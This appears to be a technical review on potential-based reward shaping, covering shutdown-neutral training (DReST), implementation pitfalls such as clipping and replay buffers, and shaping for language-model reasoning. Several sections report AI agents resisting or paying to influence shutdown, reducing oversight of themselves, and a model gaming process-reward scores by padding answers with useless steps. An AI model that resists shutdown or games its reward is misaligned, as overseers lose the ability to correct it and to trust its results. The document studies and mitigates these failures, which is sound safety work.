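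Suppose there are two lengths and two runs, δ = 0.9, and the agent always collects everything it can. The agent earns 1 in the first run. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.949 if it repeats the length and 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.054 if it switches. Always choosing the same length therefore gives 1.949 in total, while choosing the length by coin toss before each run gives 2.001 on average. Switching lengths in the second run would give more still, 2.054, so the designer must ensure that the agent cannot remember earlier runs or tell which run it is in.

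Under this condition, Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected return over a series of at least two runs is maximally useful and maximally neutral. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, neutrality ranges from 0 when the agent always chooses the same length to 1 when it chooses each with equal probability.

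They trained ten agents with DReST and ten on the coins alone, using a simple policy-gradient method with a table instead of a neural network. In the main gridworld, the DReST agents reached a neutrality of 0.99 and a usefulness of 0.90, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the agents trained on coins alone. In another gridworld they left out the division by m, as a designer might have to if m is unknown. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither length offered more than ten times the reward of the other. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still chooses one length about 89 per cent of the time.

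Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses between short and long runs with equal probability would not therefore resist shutdown half the time. Their reason is that outside a gridworld, every option leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so resisting only shifts the probabilities. An agent with no preference between the outcomes has no reason to give up anything to shift them. They compare it to a customer who is happy to let a wheel pick an ice cream flavour and so would not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

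This step needs three assumptions that do not follow from the theorem about DReST. The agent must never accept a loss to bring about such shifts, it must never choose an option when it prefers another available one, and resisting must always leave it worse off in some way. Thornley and colleagues argue that training will tend to produce the first two, since an agent that accepts a loss to bring about a shift could have achieved the same shift without the loss by changing its random choices elsewhere. They call the overall argument "somewhat speculative".

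### When the trained agent is not optimal

All three methods rely on the agent finding an optimal policy for the modified reward, which a trained agent may not do. With potential-based shaping, an agent that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.05 short on the task. An agent with the same shortfall under a side-effect penalty may break the vase. If the penalty for breaking it is 0.2, the short route returns 0.81 − 0.2 = 0.61, only 0.046 less than the detour. A larger penalty widens this gap.

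In the table of side effects, the exact agents found the optimal policies for their rewards, and those given the future-task reward caused no side effects. When a neural network estimated that reward, side effects returned in every environment.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) trained neural-network agents with DReST and tested them in new gridworlds. With PPO, the DReST agents scored 0.75 on neutrality and 0.74 on usefulness, while the theorem gives 1 for both at the optimum. Agents trained on the coins alone scored 0 on neutrality and 0.67 on usefulness. The DReST agents were perhaps more useful because their random choices protect them against overfitting.

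They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new descriptions, it scored 1 for usefulness and 0.97 for neutrality. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out, usefulness measures performance relative to the length of the run. If a short run offers a coin worth 2 and a long run offers one worth 4, an agent with perfect scores collects 3 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 4.

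The language model then faced 100 scenarios in which it could reduce human oversight by influencing an overseer. It did so in 47 per cent of them, compared with 91 per cent for a model trained without DReST. With only two options, 47 per cent is close to chance, whereas the theory predicts that a neutral agent would never give something up to influence the overseer.

For a revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen and colleagues fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and let them pay to influence when shutdown occurs. They report that DReST roughly halved the average probability of doing so. Qwen's dropped to 0.30, compared with 0.62 before, and Llama's to 0.23, compared with 0.42. With DReST, influencing shutdown was almost never the most likely choice. This is a substantial improvement, but the probabilities are still far from 0, and some of the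 drop could come from the models learning to choose more randomly in general.

Developers can also test for resistance to shutdown without assuming that training found the optimum. *ShutdownMod* (2026) takes recorded runs of language-model agents, inserts a shutdown request and checks whether the agent stops. Some agents that refused said they did so to finish the task. The agent can verify a signature on the request, which helps distinguish resistance from reasonable suspicion that the request is forged.

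## Checking that a deep learning implementation still meets the theorem

An agent can also miss the intended optimum because its code trains on a different reward from the one in the proof. Before updating the network, a deep learning system may clip rewards, rescale them, sum them over several steps or store them for later use. The invariance proofs do not cover these operations, so a designer has to check each one.

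### What policy-gradient methods leave unchanged

Policy-gradient methods rely on the advantage of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, show that potential-based shaping leaves the advantages of every policy unchanged. It lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels in the difference.

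A policy-gradient learner changes the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Learners usually subtract a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action, from that return. This leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. Shaping lowers the return from state s by Φ(s), so the potential acts as a baseline.

Suppose the agent in the A–B environment uses a softmax with one adjustable number to choose its action at B, and finishes from there with probability 0.5. Finishing is worth 1, and going back is worth about 0.68 under this policy. The table shows how far each action moves that number towards finishing, at a learning rate of 1.

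| Φ(B) | After finishing | After going back, on average | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.34 | 0.08 |
| 0.84, the policy's value in B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 100 | −49.50 | 49.66 | 0.08 |

The average is always the same, but with Φ(B) = 100 the learner would need a huge number of samples to detect it.

The cancellation requires the full discounted return. Most implementations replace part of it with a critic's estimates to reduce noise. Schulman and colleagues' generalized advantage estimator adds up the critic's one-step errors,

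δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

with weights 1, γλ, (γλ)² and so on, where V is now the critic's estimate and λ lies between 0 and 1. Each δₜ is a shaped reward with the critic as its potential. At λ = 1, the critic's terms telescope and leave the return minus V(sₜ). At a smaller λ, the weights shrink faster than the γ in the shaping formula allows for, the terms no longer cancel, and errors in the critic bias the estimate.

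The same applies to the designer's potential. If the critic has learned the shaped values, V − Φ, every δₜ is the same as without shaping. A new critic that outputs 0 everywhere has not learned this offset. Let Φ(A) = 2 and Φ(B) = 0. Going back once and then finishing gives rewards of 1.8, −2 and 1, and the estimated advantage of going back depends on λ:

| λ | Going back once, then finishing | Finishing at once |
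|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.82 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

When λ is below about 0.61, the learner initially favours the wrong action. In a real system, the agent would head for high-potential states early in training and stop doing so as the critic improved. An n-step return has the same weakness because it leaves a γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) term for the critic to cancel.

To test the code, a designer can compute the advantages for one batch twice, first from the task rewards with a critic V, then from the shaped rewards with V − Φ. The results should agree to within rounding error at every λ. A larger difference suggests a wrong discount, a nonzero terminal potential, or an operation that alters the reward before it reaches the learner.

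### Clipping

Many systems clip every reward to between −1 and 1 so that a few large rewards do not dominate training. If the code adds the shaping reward first, clipping can reduce the gain from entering a state and the loss from leaving it by different amounts. Let Φ(B) = 3 and the other potentials be 0:

| Move | Shaped reward | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.7 | 1 |
| B back to A | −3 | −1 |
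| Finish from B | −2 | −1 |

With clipping, each lap starting from A is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so looping forever is worth 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53, while finishing as soon as possible is worth only 0.1. Without clipping, looping is worth 0 and finishing is worth 0.9. Clipping makes looping optimal once Φ(B) exceeds about 1.53. It has no effect if Φ(B) is between 0 and 1.

Signs that clipping is changing the shaped reward R + F include many rewards at exactly 1 and −1 and an agent that keeps moving in and out of high-potential states. The designer can check by counting the transitions on which clipping changes R + F. If there are any, the designer can scale the potential down, or clip only the task reward and add F afterwards. Clipping the task reward may change the task itself, but shaping then doesn't change it further.

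### Normalisation

Dividing every reward by the same positive constant is safe, but systems that normalise rewards usually divide by a running estimate of their spread, which changes during training. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, Φ(B) = 3, and the divisor rises from 1 to 1.1 while the agent is in B. The agent gains 2.7 on entering and loses 3/1.1 ≈ 2.73 on leaving, or 2.45 after discounting, so the visit adds about 0.25 to its return. The same error occurs when a designer fades out a shaping reward by multiplying all of it by a changing weight. With normalisation, the error disappears as the estimate settles, and a designer can avoid it by storing raw rewards and dividing all the rewards in each training batch by the same number.

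Some normalisers also subtract the average reward, which can do lasting damage in episodic tasks. An agent that loops with Φ(B) = 3 receives 2.7 and −3 in turn, an average of −0.15. Subtracting this average adds 0.15 to every step. From B, finishing is then worth 1 − 3 + 0.15 = −1.85, while looping forever is worth −3 + 0.15/0.1 = −1.5. If a learner happened to loop early in training, subtracting the resulting average would therefore make looping optimal.

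A large potential also makes the task reward small after normalisation. The looping agent's rewards have a standard deviation of 2.85, and dividing by it shrinks the action gap from 0.19 to about 0.07. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task and shaping rewards separately and considering separate normalisation. Separate normalisation is safe with fixed divisors, because a potential divided by a positive constant is still a potential.

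One way to test a normaliser is to freeze its statistics and compare two finished episodes that start in the same state. The difference between their normalised returns should equal the difference between their task returns divided by the normaliser's divisor. If the normaliser subtracts an average, episodes of different lengths will fail the test.

### Multi-step returns

Many learners update a value estimate using the discounted rewards from the next n steps plus γⁿ times the estimated value of the state reached, sₜ₊ₙ. With a fixed potential Φ, the discounted shaping rewards over those steps add up to γⁿΦ(sₜ₊ₙ) − Φ(sₜ), and an accurate value estimate for sₜ₊ₙ cancels the first term.

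If the potential changes, Bahrpeyma notes that each transition in the window must keep its own matching pair of potentials, or the code must recompute the whole window with one version. Suppose a stored window goes from A to B, back to A and to B again, and Φ(B) has since fallen from 3 to 2. If the code recomputes only the last two steps, the shaping rewards are 2.7, −2 and 1.8, with a discounted sum of 2.36. Recomputing all three gives 1.8, −2 and 1.8, with a sum of 1.46. The difference of 0.9 is a bonus for entering B that later shaping rewards never cancel, and it is nearly five times the action gap.

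This error makes the agent prefer states whose potential has recently changed. A unit test can catch it by subtracting the task rewards from sampled windows and checking that the remainder depends only on the potentials at the two ends of each window.

### Three requirements for a replay buffer

Off-policy learners train on a replay buffer of past transitions. A fixed potential causes no difficulty here, because every stored shaping reward remains correct. If the potential changes, the correct reward for a transition depends on when the agent collected it. Bahrpeyma separates three requirements that people often confuse:

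- **Pairing.** The agent must lose the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arrival, as the theorem for changing potentials requires.
- **Faithful storage.** The buffer must hold the shaping reward that the agent actually received.
- **A stable learning target.** The values the critic is learning must not shift because of changes in the potential.

No storage policy he considers meets all three without some cost:

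| Storage policy | Pairing | Faithful storage | Stable target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both potentials from the time of collection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Recompute both with the current potential | Replaced by the fixed-potential formula | No | Only until the next recomputation |
| Recompute only the arrival potential | No | No | No |
| Change the potential only between training phases, and empty or reweight the buffer | Approximately, within a phase | Approximately, within a phase | Approximately, within a phase |
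| Limit how fast the potential changes | Exact if the code stores both potentials, otherwise approximate | Exact if the code stores both potentials, otherwise approximate | Approximately |

Faithfully stored rewards can still mislead the learner. If Φ(B) has fallen and the stored attempts at finishing all predate the change, finishing looks worse than it is, as with the outdated estimates described earlier. A few new attempts would correct the estimate if there were no buffer, but the old samples keep lowering it until they leave the buffer. Recomputing every reward with the current potential solves the problem immediately.

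Recomputing only one of the two terms in each shaping reward is much worse. If Φ(B) rises from 0.5 to 3 and the code updates only the arrival term, the agent gets a shaping reward of 2.7 for entering B and −0.5 for leaving it. With the second reward discounted, each lap adds 2.7 − 0.45 = 2.25, and looping becomes optimal.

Bahrpeyma lists three less obvious conditions for changing the potential only between phases: the potential must stay frozen for every critic update in the phase, the code must refresh any delayed copy of the critic on a matching schedule, and multi-step returns must not span two phases. Learners that train only on fresh data avoid the storage problem, but the potential can still change faster than their critics can adapt.

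*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a potential that changes during training can hurt performance. A language model translates an operator's instructions into weights for five features of the state, such as how well the team covers its targets, and the potential is the weighted sum. QMIX trains the team of agents from a buffer of 5,000 episodes. In Simple Spread, where the agents must spread out to cover a set of landmarks, the team succeeded in 74.4 per cent of test episodes without shaping. Success fell to 15.2 per cent with weights that changed during training, but rose to 86.7 per cent when the changes were smoothed with a moving average.

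Keddouri and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to broken pairing, because their formula uses the same version of the potential in both terms. But they also say the weights change per episode. If the weights stay fixed within an episode, its shaping rewards still telescope and the pairing is intact. The likelier causes would then be the old rewards in the buffer and the critic's moving target, which the comparison does not separate. The shaping rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the task rewards, which rules out the simple explanation that they outweighed the task.

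An implementer can test a buffer by storing R separately, sampling some transitions, and subtracting R from the reward the learner receives. The remainder should match the shaping formula evaluated with the versions of the potential that the storage policy specifies.

### A claim of invariance with relabelled rewards

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, show a vision-language model pairs of images of a simulated robot and ask which image is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these answers. The potential is 0.9 times that score, squashed to between 0 and 1, and is 0 in terminal states. Every 4,000 steps, the program collects 20 more answers, retrains the score, and recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer.

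They claim that this preserves the optimal policies and cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem for changing potentials. Bahrpeyma objects that the published description doesn't say whether the code updates only the arrival term or both terms. If it updates only the arrival term, the terms no longer cancel. If it updates both, the buffer no longer contains the rewards that the theorem describes, and the learner faces a series of different problems with fixed potentials. He therefore records the claim as unverified.

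The method section makes the second reading much more likely. It says that the program recomputes "shaping rewards" with the updated model, and it defines a shaping reward by the usual formula, with a single Φ in both terms. The program also changes the potential only between rounds of data collection, so during each stretch of 4,000 steps, old and new transitions should have rewards from the same fixed potential. The 1999 theorem then applies to each stretch separately, and the shaped problem in every stretch has the same optimal policies as the original task.

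On this reading, Bahrpeyma is right that the cited theorem does not prove the claim about optimal policies, but the claim is still correct because the older theorem proves it. Neither theorem proves that the learner converges. After each change in the potential, the critic's estimates still contain the old potential. In the A–B environment, suppose the critic is accurate for Φ(B) = 0.5 and the potential rises to 3. The next target for entering B is 2.7 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 3.15, although the correct value is 0.9. If the learner then updates its estimate for going back, the target is −3 + 0.9 × 3.15 ≈ −0.17, compared with −2 for finishing. The agent may then keep going back until the estimates settle. Müller and Kudenko acknowledge that frequent changes in the shaped rewards may hinder convergence.

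Two details need checking in the code. The printed pseudocode stores state vectors and the shaped reward, but the potential takes images as input, so the program must also store each transition's images and a way to recover its task reward. Episodes end at a time limit, after 500 steps in one set of tasks and 280 in the other, so the potential on the last step must match how the critic treats the cut-off. A mistake there would probably matter little, because it would change the reward on only one transition per episode, by less than 0.9, whereas the task reward is 1 for every step with the object in place.

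The experiments are consistent with invariance. Across seven robot tasks, the model's preference labels were correct in 48 to 75 per cent of comparisons, while always choosing the same image would have been correct in 49.5 per cent. With five runs per method, shaping outperformed the sparse task reward alone, though only slightly in the two tasks where the labels were no better than chance. Adding a similar learned score directly to the reward, without the potential-based form, interfered with learning in three tasks.

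A more demanding test replaced the model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. Over 20 runs on a door-opening task, agents with this reversed potential did worse at first than agents with only the task reward, but later overtook them. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have improved exploration. Buffer size is another possible reason, since their list of settings shows that agents without a learned score used a buffer five times as large. The recovery is still good evidence that bad labels did not permanently change the goal of training.

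### Offsets in the potential

Adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state does not affect the optimal policy, as long as terminal potentials stay at 0. But it can determine whether a deep learning agent learns anything within its training budget. Müller and Kudenko explain why and test the effect in their 2025 paper on the effectiveness of shaping.

If all Q-value estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises the estimate for an action only if its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. A good potential should push moves towards the goal above this threshold and other moves below it. When each ordinary step gives a task reward r, they propose adding b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, with

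b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r.

This adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end an episode, so r and Q₀ no longer affect whether an ordinary move looks good or bad. For a step that ends an episode, it adds b/(1 − γ) instead.

They first tested this with tabular Q-learning on a grid, with γ = 0.95, initial estimates of −1, 0 or 1, and five runs per setting. When only the goal gave a reward, no agents except those with the matching offset learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps. When every step gave −1, agents with the matching offset either learned very quickly or did not learn at all. With Q₀ = 0, b is 1, which adds 20 to the reward on the last step of every episode, including those that time out. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

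They then used DQN with γ = 0.99 on two control tasks, with ten runs per offset:

| Task | Task reward per step | Potential | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole: keep a pole upright | 1 | Higher when the pole is closer to vertical | With b ≤ 0, agents learned faster and better than without shaping. With b > 0, episode lengths stayed close to zero |
| Mountain Car: reach the top of a hill | −1 | The car's speed | Only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies |

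The last step probably explains the Cart Pole failure. At γ = 0.99, b = 1 adds 100 to the reward for dropping the pole. Balancing forever is still better because it also collects the extra 1 on every step, but a new learner receives the 100 first. In Mountain Car, the same bonus for ending the episode encourages the agent to reach the goal. The untrained networks gave Q-values between about −1 and 1, so (1 − γ)Q₀ was at most about 0.01 in magnitude and the task reward determined the best choice of b.

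Large offsets are especially risky with clipping. Let Φ(A) = Φ(B) = −10 in the A–B environment. Each move between the two states then earns 1, and finishing earns 11. From B, finishing is worth 11 and looping is worth 10, which preserves the original difference of 1. After clipping, finishing is worth only 1, while looping is still worth 10.

An offset cannot correct every misleading reward. Müller and Kudenko point out that with a positive potential, a move earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ. This threshold is about 0.009 at γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 0.9, so a robot that approaches its goal more slowly receives a penalty. They therefore used an exponential potential with base 32 in their experiments. With a matching offset, a move at γ = 0.99 then earns a positive reward if it raises the original potential by more than about 0.003, however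 high that potential already is.

A designer can check the offset before a long run by collecting some transitions and computing the first update for each. If the updates lower the estimate for moves that raise the potential, or raise the estimate for moves that reduce the potential, the learner will start in the wrong direction. The designer should check episode ends separately, since the offset changes the reward there by b/(1 − γ), far more than the b it adds to an ordinary step.

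### Testing the whole system

Testing each component separately can miss errors that arise when components interact, so the designer should also log the rewards exactly as the learner receives them, after clipping, scaling and relabelling.

**Logged episodes can be used to check the total shaping reward.** For each finished episode, the discounted return the learner received, after undoing any constant scaling, should equal the discounted task return minus Φ(s₀). With Φ(B) = 3 and clipping, the received return minus the task return is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 instead of 0 for an episode that finishes at once, and 0.18 − 0.73 = −0.55 for one with an extra lap. The extra lap gains 0.25 from the faulty shaping and loses only 0.17 on the task, so the agent receives a higher return for taking it. An error that was the same for every episode from a given start would not change the ranking.

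Bahrpeyma recommends testing for profitable cycles and for leakage at terminal states. With correct shaping, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in s has a discounted total of exactly (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s). This can be positive when potentials are negative, so the designer should compare each loop's total with this formula. In large environments, the agent may never revisit exactly the same state, so the designer can instead train an agent on F alone. With a correct fixed potential, every policy starting from s₀ gets a return of −Φ(s₀), apart from any leftover term at a time limit. If the agent learns to do consistently better than this, its behaviour will show where the leak is.

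Bahrpeyma also recommends runs in which the shaping reward stops changing. The designer can save the potential at the point where training goes wrong, use it to recompute the shaping rewards in the whole buffer, and continue training in two runs, one with the potential frozen and one where it keeps changing. If only the frozen run recovers, the changes probably caused the problem. If neither recovers, the designer can next check clipping, episode ends and the offset, although the critic may also need time to unlearn its old estimates.

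The evaluation code should compute the task return from the original reward, without clipping or normalisation, and plot it next to the shaped return throughout training. For runs from the same start with a fixed potential, the two curves should stay Φ(s₀) apart, and a shaped return that rises while the task return falls indicates an error. Bahrpeyma suggests repeating this with a deliberately wrong potential. A poor result from that run can be hard to interpret, because a potential that satisfies the theorem may still make exploration too slow. Where a good policy is available, the designer can start training from it and first let the critic learn that policy's shaped values. If the agent then repeatedly settles on a policy with a lower task return but a higher shaped return, slow exploration cannot explain the result.

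## What carries over to the training of language models

The same theorems apply to a language model under the following mapping. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written of its answer. An action adds the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in some methods, a whole reasoning step. The episode ends with the finished answer. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) spell out this mapping in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The next state is always the old text with the new token attached, and the discount is usually 1, which is safe because a length limit ends every answer.

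Because the state contains the whole history, any potential computed from the text is a function of the state. The text only gets longer, so the model cannot return to an earlier state as the agent in the A–B environment does. But it can still collect another reward by writing another step, which has much the same effect.

### Two answers to one prompt

Suppose the task reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second model, called a process reward model, scores the text so far between 0 and 1 after each reasoning step. It gives the prompt alone a score of 0.5. One answer is correct and has two steps, with scores of 0.6 and 0.8. Another is wrong and has three steps, with scores of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95.

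A developer can add the scores to the reward directly, or use them as a potential and add the differences between consecutive scores. In the second case, the potential is 0 at the end of the answer, so the last entry in each row is the task reward minus the last score.

| Reward | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | End of answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, correct answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | – | 1 | 2.4 |
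| Scores, wrong answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.55 |
| Differences, correct answer | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Differences, wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.5 |

Adding the scores ranks the wrong answer first, partly because it has one more step. Adding the differences lowers both totals by the prompt's score of 0.5, so the correct answer is still ahead by exactly 1.

If the developer forgets to set the final potential to 0, the correct answer's total is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and the wrong answer's is 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The correct answer still gets the higher total, and always will if the scores stay strictly between 0 and 1. But the ranking of whole policies can change. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time with an average final score of 0.8 gets 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, before subtracting the starting score. A model that is right 55 per cent of the time but writes more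 convincingly, with an average final score of 0.95, gets 0.55 + 0.95 = 1.5. A network that has to use the same parameters for thousands of prompts may well face this kind of trade-off.

Some developers want a quality score to affect the outcome. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a reward model on pairs of reasoning traces that both reach the correct answer, so that its score would measure the quality of the reasoning separately from correctness. They report gains of up to 3.9 per cent from using it in reinforcement learning. Such a score can rank answers that receive the same task reward. But when every answer to a prompt is wrong, only the score distinguishes them, and this model's training data included no wrong answers.

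### Comparing answers within a group

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which needs no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the learner gives each one an advantage of

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

As *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) explains, GRPO typically applies this one number to every token in the answer.

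The shift of −0.5 then cancels. Every answer in the group starts from the same prompt, so shaping also lowers the group's average by 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The two answers get advantages of 1 and −1 with or without shaping. A correctly implemented potential therefore has no effect on a learner that uses only the total reward for the whole answer.

A final score that is not set to zero does not cancel, because it differs between answers. This does the most damage when every answer in the group is wrong. The task rewards are then all 0, so the model would learn nothing from them alone. But in a group of two wrong answers with final scores of 0.95 and 0.7, the advantages are 1 and −1, as large as if one answer had been right. Scores of 0.71 and 0.70 would give the same advantages, because the learner divides by the standard deviation.

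Shaping helps only if the learner credits each step with the rewards that come after it. From step 2 onwards, the correct answer earns 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is the task reward of 1 minus the text's score of 0.6 before that step. Step 2 cannot change that earlier score, so the score acts as a baseline and may reduce noise.

Normalising the shaping rewards one at a time spoils this. The seven shaping rewards in the example add up to −1, so their average is −1/7, and subtracting it adds about 0.14 to each reward. The wrong answer has one more shaping reward than the correct one, so its total rises by about 0.14 more, only because it is longer.

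### Step scores that reward repetition

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, adding a process reward model's scores directly to a reward for correct answers. The small model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such answer earned a total of 146, while the reward for a correct answer was only 5 in their main set-up.

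In that answer, the process reward model correctly gave the useless steps low scores, about 0.12 to 0.20. But any positive score still adds to the total, and 42 steps at 0.12 add up to more than the reward for a correct answer.

The way Gao and colleagues made their training labels suggests why it is better to use differences between scores than the scores themselves. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight sampled continuations reached the right answer, so the score estimates whether the text so far can still lead to success. This makes the score a natural potential. A useless step barely changes the chance of success, so the change in score is about 0 even when the score itself is high.

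They tried two repairs. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from every score and sets anything above 0 to 0, so no step can earn a positive reward. (This differs from clipping the combined reward, which can break correct shaping.) Clip removes the gain from repetition but can still change which policy is optimal. For example, with a task reward of 1, a correct answer that needs eleven steps, each 0.1 below the threshold, totals −0.1, which is less than the 0 for a short wrong answer with no deductions.

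"Delta" gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step gets its full score and the last step gets only the task reward. In the two-answer example, the totals are 1.6 and 0.7, because the first step's score remains in each.

The timing matters more than this leftover term. In potential-based shaping, the rewards from any step onwards add up to minus the previous score, which the step cannot affect. With Delta, as Gao and colleagues prove, they add up to the step's own score, so every step before the last still earns a bonus for its score. A model can gain a little by writing one useless step before finishing, but it gains no more by writing ten, so the reward no longer encourages endless repetition.

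| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH, taking the most likely token each time | Accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus step scores, after one epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after two epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Plus normalised step scores, after five epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
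| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The harm from raw step scores is large and clear, and normalising them only delayed it. The benefit of the repaired scores is much smaller. Compared with rewarding correct answers alone, using Clip and Delta together changed the first kind of accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points across six models, and raised accuracy with random sampling by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The tables don't include the spread over repeated runs, so some of these differences could be noise. The combination may work best because clipped scores are never positive, which removes the small bonus that Delta leaves for a useless step.

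Later work has not solved the problem. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists meaningless repetition among the common ways models exploit their rewards. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used no process reward model because they thought that checkable answers gave enough of a signal and that scoring steps would introduce new failures.

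### Spreading a final score over the tokens

Another approach divides a single score for the finished answer among its tokens. Chan and colleagues divide it in proportion to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how much each token contributes to the model's internal summary of the answer. If the final score is 4 and three tokens have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, they receive rewards of 0.8, 2 and 1.2.

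Chan and colleagues present this as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the final score times the sum of the weights so far. But this potential equals the final score at the end of the answer, where it should be 0, and it depends on tokens that the model has not yet written. In the formula they analyse, the model also receives the original score, so the answer above earns 8 in total. Every answer's total doubles, so the ranking of answers stays the same even though the shaping does not cancel. Their practical version weights the two parts so that the total stays at 4, which also keeps the ranking.

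Even when the rewards for individual tokens add up to the correct total, a learner that credits each token only with rewards from that token onward can favor the worse answer. For example, a model may have two choices for its last token. One leads to a final score of 4, of which the last token receives a tenth, or 0.4. The other leads to a score of 3, of which the last token receives half, or 1.5. The first answer is better, but the learner credits the second choice with a larger reward because most of the first answer's score went to earlier tokens. Corrections for exploration bonuses have the same problem when a bonus depends on later actions.

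*RED* (2024) avoids both problems. Each token's reward is the change in the reward model's score when that token is added. These rewards add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score of the prompt. This is potential-based shaping with a final potential of 0, because the finished answer's score is the task reward R and stays in the sum. The reward model may score partial answers inaccurately, but those errors cancel in the sum.

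The experiments by Chan and colleagues support dense rewards more clearly than they support attention weights. The table compares average rewards during training on three tasks when the reward is given all at once at the end, as is usual, split equally among the tokens, or split according to attention.

| Task | Single reward at the end | Equal shares | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
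| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens gave most of the improvement, without any information about which tokens mattered. On film reviews, dividing it by attention did much better than equal shares or a single reward, and the model matched the best single-reward result in fewer than half as many steps. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, training often became unstable with a single reward but stayed stable with either way of dividing it.

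Some newer schemes do not keep the total reward fixed. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) divides the reward for each reasoning step among its tokens according to their influence, and also gives every token the step's reward as a baseline. The baseline limits the damage when a token's influence is misjudged. But if a learner adds up these token rewards, a longer correct step gets more reward than a shorter one.

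### Potentials as a theorem and as a model to imitate

*HarnessMDP* (2026), which trains a controller for the software around a language model, proves a version of the 1999 theorem for tasks with a limited number of steps. But its experiments set the potential to 0 everywhere, so they provide no evidence about shaping. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the theorem's usual conditions on the discount and the final potential to agents that act over several turns.

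*Length Value Model* (2026) applies the theorem token by token, with a potential based on predicted length. If the potential is fixed and its final value is 0, a long and a short answer to the same prompt receive the same total shaping, so a developer cannot use this method to make the best answers shorter.

*PGPO* (2026) uses the theorem only as inspiration. It estimates potentials from groups of runs and uses their one-step differences as advantages. If each potential equals the true chance of success under the current policy, the difference is the true advantage of the step. If the estimate for a state is too high, the step that reaches the state gets too much credit and the next step gets too little. These errors would cancel in a sum of rewards, but here they affect different actions, so the cancellation does not protect the policy.

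*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) assigns rewards to the individual steps, called tactics, of formal mathematical proofs checked by the program Lean. Every tactic in a valid proof gets a reward of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1. The learner subtracts the group's success rate from these rewards and adds the result to the advantage of each tactic's first token.

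The ideal potential would be the probability that the model can complete the proof from its current point. Kim and Yun call this a "normative model" for their rewards and say explicitly that they do not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. They also show that one can write the rewards along any single proof as differences of a potential, by setting the potential to 0 at the end and working backwards. But this gives a different potential for each proof. The unproved theorem has a potential of −3 in a valid proof of three tactics, but 0.2 in a failed proof with an error in the third tactic. The shaping theorem requires the potential of that state to be the same in both.

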